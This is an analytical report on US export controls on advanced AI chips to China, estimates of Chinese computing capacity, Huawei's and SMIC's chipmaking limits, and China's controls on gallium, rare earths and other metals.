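Since October 2022, companies have needed a US licence to sell the best AI chips to China, and until 2026 they had little chance of getting one. The controls have kept most of these chips out of mainland China, but Chinese companies have bought weaker models, rented chips in other countries and used smuggled ones. Counting chips made in China, they had the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, a seventh of the world's AI compute. In 2026 the US government began to license a stronger chip, Nvidia's H200, but the Chinese government blocked most of the imports.

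### How the rules measure a chip

Earlier US chip controls mostly applied to named companies such as Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The October 2022 rule applied to all of China and restricted chips based on their performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, measures performance mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations.

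An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). It performs twice as many 8-bit operations a second, which gives the same TPP. A chipmaker therefore can't lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed at a different precision.

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached both of two limits, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of about 5,000, reached both. Nvidia then slowed the data links on the A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Slower links are a handicap when thousands of chips train one model, but the H800 could do arithmetic as fast as the H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls both chips "barely downgraded".

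BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test and requiring a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The new rule also covered chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre was high enough, so that companies couldn't avoid the limit by selling many small, fast chips instead.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. TPP doesn't count memory speed, which matters more than arithmetic speed when a model is writing an answer. ChinaTalk describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 for serving users.

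The table shows ChinaTalk's estimates of Nvidia's legal sales, which draw on Epoch AI's data.

| Chip | Sold legally to China | TPP | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | about 5,000 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | about 5,000 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | about 15,800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | after October 2023, to April 2025 | about 2,400 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

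Legal imports come to roughly 460,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), including about 22,000 from AMD. This total understates the chips' value for inference. If an H20 is as useful as an H100 for serving users, the inference total is about 1.7 million H100e.

### From the H20 ban to the January 2026 rule

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, which stopped sales. In August the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved sales of the H20 and AMD's similar MI308 on condition that the government received 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service questioned whether this condition was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids BIS to charge for licences. ChinaTalk counts no H20 sales after April 2025, so the approval seems to have done little for Nvidia.

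President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the much faster H200. The new policy followed on 13 January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Until then BIS had started from a presumption that it would refuse such a licence. It now judges each application on its merits if the chip meets two limits, which appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026):

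- a TPP below 21,000
- total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so its TPP is also about 15,800. Its memory delivers 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer B200 is far above the limit, with roughly 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

The rule also limits a company's shipments of a chip to China to 50% of its shipments of that chip to US customers, so a company that has shipped a million H200s to US customers can send at most 500,000 to China. The company must also certify that the exports won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

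Before each shipment leaves the country, an independent US laboratory must test a sample, which makes the chips subject to the 25% import duty of January 2026. Collecting its share as an import duty may help the government avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes.

The change covers only buyers located in China or Macau. By default, BIS still refuses licences for Chinese companies' sites in other countries.

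### Few H200s reached the mainland

By May the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. None of the chips had arrived, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the Chinese government was blocking the purchases to protect its own chip industry.

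Some sales had gone through by July. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "very few shipments" compared with the number of licences, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious* (2026). Its publisher, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a Washington research institute that wants tighter controls. Kessler said buyers had to accept inspections but didn't say whether any had taken place.

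That month Chinese officials reportedly told several companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. The officials wanted the companies to use Chinese chips for inference where possible. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent were getting their first deliveries. Each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

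Many of the chips seem to have stopped in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story from early November, cites two unnamed people who said about 600,000 were waiting there. One person said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping any (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) also reports that Nvidia left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter. Kress gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. One guess is that Nvidia had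 little incentive to send more chips to a warehouse in Hong Kong, especially if it could use the memory and factory capacity for newer models.

The $2.4 billion in revenue is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in storage. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, it would pay for about 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may not have recorded the stored chips as sold, or the two sources may have overstated how many there are. The estimate of 80,000 fits better with deliveries of about 10,000 to each of several companies.

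### What the 879,000 approvals mean

US licensing records released on 19 November show approvals for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD AI chips for China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) describes the release of the records. The total counts chips approved for export, not chips delivered.

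BIS approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). This was about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to sell. The tables of approvals are dated 11 May and labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). They don't show what happened to the chips afterwards.

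ByteDance and Tencent, with their subsidiaries, each got approval for 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. Alibaba could buy 75,000 from Nvidia, and the ride-hailing company DiDi and the video app Kuaishou could each buy 75,000 from AMD. Together, these companies could buy 300,000 AMD chips. If those are all MI325Xs, the 50% cap would require AMD to ship 600,000 to American customers before it could deliver the full amount.

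The committee criticised BIS for approving sales to Alibaba, Tencent and other companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. But the Pentagon added Alibaba to the list in June, after BIS had approved its purchase, and Inquisitr reports that some other buyers were also added after BIS approved theirs. The committee also says that Nvidia asked to sell through companies that may be fronts for smugglers.

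If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have added nearly a million H100e, about a third of what Chinese companies had at the end of 2025. Nvidia's revenue suggests that about 80,000 H100e arrived, which would add about 3%.

### China's compute by source

ChinaTalk estimated in early 2026 how much computing power Chinese companies could use and where they got it.

| Source | Best estimate, H100e | 90% range, H100e | Method |
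|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sales estimates from Epoch AI |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Simulations based on reported cases |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Company reports and Epoch AI data |
| Rented capacity abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Simulation based on known data centres |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | Sum of the above |

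The figures for legal imports are the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD publish their accounts. Chinese chipmakers' sales are also fairly well documented, but it is less clear whether their chips perform as advertised.

Rented capacity is the largest source and the least certain. It includes data centres that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba use in Southeast Asia, among them a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with the US company Oracle. ChinaTalk's estimate includes an allowance for unreported sites. The four big American cloud companies declined to tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers. The estimate also predates a November 2026 US rule on data centres abroad.

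ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader objected, with good reason. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with others in the same building, and a developer in Beijing can start the run and collect the result remotely. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

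The total range of 1.8 to 4.8 million comes from adding the four low ends together and the four high ends together. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, the estimates are unlikely to be all too low or all too high, so the real 90% range should be narrower. ChinaTalk claims only to be right within a factor of ten.

Other evidence suggests the estimate is much better than that. A second ChinaTalk author worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese models need for training and serving users, and also got about 2.8 million. A Chinese government speech put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (quadrillions of operations a second) at the end of 2025. If those are 16-bit operations, that is about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

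Without the controls, China might have bought AI chips in line with its share of the world economy, about 17%. That would have given it 3.4 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. It actually had about 0.9 million H100e of foreign chips on its own soil, including smuggled ones, or 73% less. Counting rented chips, Chinese companies could use about 1.9 million, only 43% less. These percentages are rough, because China's share without controls might have been higher or lower than 17%. But on any such assumption, renting made up for a large part of what Chinese companies couldn't import.

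### Smuggling and enforcement

ChinaTalk takes its figure for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank whose median estimate was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran its own simulation, which picked a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, added up the results and repeated this 200,000 times. The median was 312,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 176,000 to 565,000.

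A single case can change these estimates substantially. The median estimate for 2025 was only 240,000 until reports emerged of an alleged plot by executives of Supermicro, a US server maker, to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. The Financial Times had earlier reported that smugglers brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in one quarter of 2025.

By these estimates, China has received about as much computing power from smuggled chips as from legal imports. This smuggling seriously weakens the controls, though it supplies only about 2% of the world total. Smuggled chips may also be less useful because Nvidia won't service them.

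In December 2025 the US Justice Department arrested two men while investigating a Houston ring that allegedly sent H200s and other chips to Chinese companies. In November 2026 California's attorney general subpoenaed Nvidia to find out whether its advanced chips had reached China and whether it had misled investors, EconoTimes reports. Such cases show that the authorities catch some large shipments, but they don't show what share of the total is caught.

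BIS has lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, according to a Bloomberg analysis that Tom's Hardware reported. The roughly 430 who remain also work on tariff investigations. Licence approvals now take months, partly because Kessler insists on examining nearly every application himself. BIS expected the H200 rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year, and each approval creates inspections to carry out and sales figures to check.

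### Have the controls worked?

The chairmen of two House committees, who both favour tighter controls, said in April 2026 after a classified briefing that the existing controls had preserved an American lead (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). Outsiders can't check what the briefing contained. One of the chairmen, Brian Mast, had argued in January that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell there freely (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*, 2026).

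Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China in six months, representing more computing power than Chinese companies had in total. The number may be inflated, because buyers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need, but it still suggests that Chinese demand far exceeds supply. It doesn't show whether the shortage has held back Chinese models.

High prices for H200s in China are weaker evidence that the US controls have cut access. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000) on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. The US government relaxed its rules during that year, so the Chinese government's restrictions and the worldwide chip shortage are more likely reasons for the increase.

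Critics of the controls point to smuggled chips and rented capacity, which together make up roughly half of ChinaTalk's total. Stopping the smuggling would take more enforcement, while much of the renting was legal. They also say the controls deprive American companies of a large market. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card allowed under the current rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

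*Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of China's orders for the RTX PRO 5500, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards. A later Tom's Hardware report, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*, puts the share at 1% and attributes it to a supply shortage. Nvidia's output therefore limits sales of this card in China more than US law does. The shortage also reduces what the controls cost Nvidia today, since other customers would buy most of the chips it can't sell in China.

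The controls could do more harm in the longer term. Chinese developers who adapt their software to Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia, and their orders help Huawei improve. James thinks the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia to win back the market. The Congressional Research Service points out that China set itself the goal of a world-leading chip industry in 2014, long before the controls, so it would probably have kept pursuing self-reliance without them. But the controls have given Chinese officials a strong reason to pursue it faster.

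FDD opposes even small sales of H200s, arguing that such sales relieve pressure on Chinese AI companies while China builds up its own industry. The sales so far have barely changed China's total, but they could matter more to individual companies. With 10,000 H200s, a developer could train a large model in a few weeks.

The Chinese government seems to have made a similar calculation. It let in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and kept most of the rest out so that companies would buy Chinese chips for inference. As long as it keeps that policy, more US licences for the H200 will do little to increase imports. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, might be different. The US government still doesn't allow their sale to China, so the Chinese government hasn't had to decide whether to let them in. Servers with eight of them sell unofficially in China for more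 than 20 million yuan.

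## Can China make enough AI chips of its own?

China can make AI chips, but not enough to replace the ones it can't import, and they are much slower than Nvidia's. Huawei, its largest AI chip designer, should produce the equivalent of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The main causes of the gap are export controls on lithography machines and on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei has several ways to get more out of weaker chips, but Epoch AI doesn't expect it to catch up by 2030.

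### Printing fine circuits without EUV

According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), the US and its allies began restricting sales of chipmaking machines to China during the first Trump administration and later widened the restrictions. US rules also bar TSMC and other foreign chipmakers from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, so those companies depend on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which has no EUV machines.

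SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nm, compared with 13.5 nm for EUV, so a single exposure can't print lines as close together. SMIC gets around this with multipatterning, printing some of the lines first and then more in the gaps between them. Every extra pass takes machine time, so the fab finishes fewer wafers. Each pass must also line up with the last to within a few nanometres, and a small error can ruin the chip. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite yields below 50% for SMIC's 7 nm process and about 90% for TSMC's.

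Low yields are worst for large dies. If defects fall at random on a wafer, with an average of D per square millimetre, the share of dies of area A that escape them is

yield = e^(−D × A)

In an Epoch AI example, a 137 mm² phone processor yields 70%, while an 800 mm² die would yield only 12% at the same defect density. By the same formula, the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, would yield 18%, and 400 mm² dies would yield 35%.

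This probably explains why Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² and is slower than the 910C, at 0.5 H100e instead of 0.76. TSMC had made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 relies much more on SMIC. By McGuire's count, Huawei illicitly obtained nearly three million dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024.

SMIC also fits fewer transistors into each square millimetre, as Epoch AI's comparison shows.

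| Process | Chips expected to use it | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+3 | Ascend 950 and 960 | 113 |
| SMIC N+4 | Ascend 970 (2028), probably | 137 |
| TSMC N3P | Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 224 |
| TSMC A16, two stacked layers | Nvidia Feynman (2028), reportedly | over 500 |

SMIC is still improving. A teardown of a phone chip made with its N+3 process showed denser circuits than before, but the chip was much less efficient than those of foreign rivals (Lee 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5 nm process this decade, and doesn't expect a Chinese EUV machine until after 2030.

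### Memory limits the number of chips

The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had already stockpiled about 13 million stacks, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Huawei will then need smuggled memory or Chinese suppliers, mainly ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT).

CXMT has made small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory used in Nvidia's H200, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In late October, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that CXMT would start production within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its chips worked. Around 70% of SK Hynix's work, so CXMT would get roughly a third as much usable memory from the same number of wafers. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess,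 2026) attributes CXMT's decision to start production to China's memory shortage.

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by calculating how many chips each source of memory could support. The table shows these estimates converted into H100e.

| Chip | Memory | Number of chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
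| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1.5 million | | about 870,000 |

Epoch AI puts Huawei's total at 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Nvidia should make 5.9 million chips, about four times as many as Huawei, but they provide 23 million H100e, about 26 times as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share reaches only 6%.

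The figures for smuggled memory are the most speculative, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. But tripling them would raise Huawei's share only to about 5%. McGuire similarly estimated, from published production estimates and Huawei's and Nvidia's roadmaps, that Huawei's output in 2026 would be under 3% of Nvidia's, or 4% on aggressive assumptions.

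SMIC's factories are also short of capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call this a more immediate constraint than chip design, though memory may be an even tighter one. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could get up to 1.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 of its 910C chips, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of HBM. Epoch AI now puts Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 chips, so Huawei probably had more memory than SemiAnalysis thought. If Chinese memory production grows as planned, SMIC's wafers could become the scarcer input.

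### Chip performance matters more later

Memory supply determines how many chips Huawei can finish, and the chips' design determines how much computing power goes with each gigabyte of memory. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead into these two parts, counting only the chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM:

lead in output = lead in usable HBM × lead in computing power per gigabyte

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
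- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later, which would narrow the memory gap. But Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's over the same period. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies supplied would cost over $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to only 11% of Nvidia's.

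The forecast for 2028 depends on Rubin Ultra, a chip Nvidia hasn't finished designing. Epoch AI assumes it will have 256 gigabytes of memory, but reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. With a terabyte, Nvidia would have a much smaller lead in computing power per gigabyte. Huawei also does better on memory bandwidth. By that measure, its output from Chinese HBM would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028.

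Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2030, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory. That is less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

Huawei now plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than it had previously planned, according to 董静's *华为全联接大会* (2026). Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, say the new roadmap aims for a sevenfold gain over two generations, up from fourfold in the earlier one. Part of the gain comes from lower-precision arithmetic, which doesn't require denser transistors. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

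### Getting more from weaker chips

Huawei's most advanced approach is to link more chips together. Nvidia connects 72 chips so that each can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips, and its planned Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192. In a system that large, distant chips share links and may have to wait for each other, so the software must keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips. This is easier with some mixture-of-experts models, which divide their weights into many groups, called experts, and use only a few for each token.

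Huawei says it has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). It didn't say how many chips each contains, but they can't all be full-size SuperPoDs, because a thousand of those would need 8 million chips, more than five times Huawei's estimated output this year. The machine Huawei exhibited in July had 1,024 chips.

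Huawei is also saving its HBM for the work that needs it most. It designed the 950PR for reading prompts and the 950DT for work that needs more memory bandwidth, such as writing answers. The 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. The 950PR probably uses a type of memory that is related to phone memory and that CXMT can make in volume. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that CXMT recently announced higher-capacity phone memory. Huawei could therefore use this approach more widely.

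In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack two or more layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. It reports that stacking raised transistor density by 54% and cut power use by 41% in its 2026 phone chip. China can still import most of the machines needed to bond the layers. But AI chips are larger and hotter than phone chips, and a stack works only if both dies do. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacked phone chips would work, but fewer than 2% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies would. Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia reportedly expects to stack much denser circuits.

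Software is another weakness. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is newer, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. CANN could improve quickly, because the chip shortage gives Chinese AI companies a strong reason to help find and fix its faults.

### Chinese models on Chinese chips

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, has struggled to train models on Huawei's Ascend chips but has made some progress. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. In April 2026 it released a preview of V4, a model it had optimised for Ascend. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training, but it is unclear which part.

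In a leaked talk with investors in July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had been promised about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to some 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference, but estimates that for training one Nvidia GB300 matches eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend chips. The 16,000 chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of the later training, but there is no evidence that DeepSeek used them for the initial training of its V4 model, which takes the most compute.

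The delivery company Meituan offers better evidence that large-scale training is possible. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model uses only about 48 billion weights for each token and trained on 35 trillion tokens, so at six operations per weight per token, training would have taken about 10²⁵ operations. Cunningham estimates that this would take 33 days on chips like Huawei's older Ascend 910B, and considers Meituan's claim technically feasible. But LongCat is less capable than the leading models, and if Meituan used 910Bs, TSMC may have made many of their dies.

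Cunningham also estimates that a training run about twice the size of LongCat's would take 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's weaker Ascend 950DTs, and around five days on the same number of GB300s. A Chinese developer can therefore train a large model on Huawei's chips, but it needs far more chips or far more time, and has less capacity left for experiments.

### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's Horinger data centre is one of the largest in China, but it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images. They identified the rooftop cooling units and calculated how much heat these could remove, and so how much power the computers could use. They used blurred fan blades and water vapour to tell which buildings were running, and assumed that Huawei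 had filled the buildings with the chips it was selling four months earlier.

By this method, three buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Together, these chips provide 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. A fourth building should open in late December and raise the total to about 104,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

The next building after that isn't due until early 2028. It should hold Ascend 950s and add about 37,000 H100e while using 135 megawatts. The first three buildings provide more than twice that with 170 megawatts. The 950 looks inefficient in this comparison because its dies are smaller and H100e counts only 8-bit arithmetic. But Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses only about a third as much energy per token as the 910C when serving users.

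Horinger also probably gets much of its computing power from foreign components that Huawei can no longer buy legally. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

### Do the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Many Chinese commentators think US pressure will hasten the switch to Chinese chips. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), the trade researcher Huo Jianguo says Washington eases restrictions "for a while, then revokes the licenses", and that companies can respond by using domestic chips where these are good enough. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, expects Nvidia's CUDA advantage to weaken as developers adapt their software, but concedes that switching is much harder for training than for inference. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a more confident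 claim from 2025, when a Huawei executive said Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the US restrictions.

The controls have helped Chinese suppliers find customers. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from about 90% before the controls to 50% by May 2025, according to Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time. SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised its prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the memory maker CXMT, although it might have done so even without the controls because of the worldwide memory shortage.

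In 2014, China set a goal of building a world-leading chip industry, and its 2017 national AI plan named hardware as a weakness. Large state funds and subsidies followed. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) quotes observers who call the shift to Chinese chips "irreversible" whether the US tightens its controls or relaxes them. If they are right, the controls can't be the main cause of the shift.

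Strong demand also doesn't mean that China can make more chips. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). SMIC's record third-quarter sales came partly from chips for power management, memory and control, so those sales are a poor measure of its AI processor output. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips Huawei makes each year will grow by roughly half in 2026, while that of AI chips sold worldwide will grow about 2.5-fold.

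The two sets of controls probably work in opposite directions. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips send customers and money to Huawei, which helps it expand. Restrictions on machines and HBM limit that expansion, though they also give Chinese toolmakers and CXMT a protected market. So far the second set seems to affect output more. China may be getting a larger share of its AI chips from domestic suppliers while having less computing power than it would have without the controls.

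McGuire argues that Huawei's weakness shows the controls are working. It shows that they still limit China, but not how fast China's chip industry would have grown without them. Huawei could have kept using TSMC, and would probably have better chips but less reason to invest in SMIC.

The claim that the controls speed up self-sufficiency would be stronger if a Chinese EUV machine entered commercial use before 2030, or if Huawei made several million H100e in 2028 with Chinese memory, instead of the 1 million that Epoch AI expects. It would be stronger still if China advanced faster in the kinds of equipment it can't import than in those it can, since state funding alone wouldn't explain the difference. Chinese developers would also have to keep training their best models on Ascend chips when they could freely buy Nvidia's. DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot still seem to reserve Nvidia chips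 for their most important training runs.

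## What can China withhold from other countries?

China can withhold refined metals that chipmakers and their suppliers need, and has done so several times since 2023. The main ones are gallium, germanium and the rare earths, a group of 17 metals that includes yttrium and dysprosium. Chinese export controls have made some of these metals many times more expensive in other countries and forced a few factories to cut output. The controls don't seem to have stopped any AI chip production, and China has suspended the two broadest ones until January 2027.

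### What the metals do

China's power over these metals comes mainly from refining. It makes 99% of the world's newly refined low-purity gallium, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) in *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026). Its share of refining for the rare earths in magnets fell from over 90% to 84% in 2025, according to *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026) by BOFIT, a research institute at Finland's central bank. China has a tighter hold on the heavy rare earths, which include yttrium, dysprosium and terbium. The consultancy CRU estimates that China has about 99% of the capacity to separate them, as reported by 王 (2026) in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* on the Chinese news site Guancha.

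AI processors contain little of these metals. The machines that make the processors, and the equipment around them in a data centre, need more.

| Metal | In the AI processor | In chipmaking machines | Elsewhere in the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Little or none | Little | Lasers for optical links, some power supplies |
| Germanium | Small amounts in some transistors | Little | Optical fibre |
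| Yttrium | Little or none | Coatings inside etching machines | Capacitors, gas turbines |
| Dysprosium, terbium | None | Magnets in precise motors | Magnets in fans, pumps and hard disks |

About 79% of the gallium that Americans use goes into wafers of compounds such as gallium arsenide and gallium nitride, according to USGS's *Gallium Statistics and Information*. Manufacturers turn these into radio chips, lasers and power electronics. AI processors use silicon wafers, so a gallium shortage would affect a data centre mainly through its optical links and power supplies. Silicon can replace gallium nitride in many power supplies, with some loss of efficiency.

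Yttrium is the more serious concern for chipmaking. An etching machine removes material from a wafer with plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas that also erodes the machine's inner parts. Particles that flake off can land on the wafer and ruin chips, so toolmakers coat the parts with yttrium compounds. Because these coatings wear out, a long shortage could affect existing factories as well as new ones. Yttrium also protects the blades of gas turbines, including those that power some US data centres.

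Tungsten is an exception because fabs deposit it in the chip itself to connect transistors to their wiring. China produces 79% of the world's tungsten, according to Akimitsu. In *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?*, Ma (2026) describes recent constraints on tungsten supply as a growing weakness for chipmakers.

### The controls so far

The Chinese government first required export licences, which let it approve or refuse each sale, then added a ban and wider rules as its dispute with the United States grew.

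| Date | Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for exports of gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of dual-use goods to US military users | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including yttrium, dysprosium and terbium | In force |
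| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, some equipment, and foreign goods with Chinese content | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

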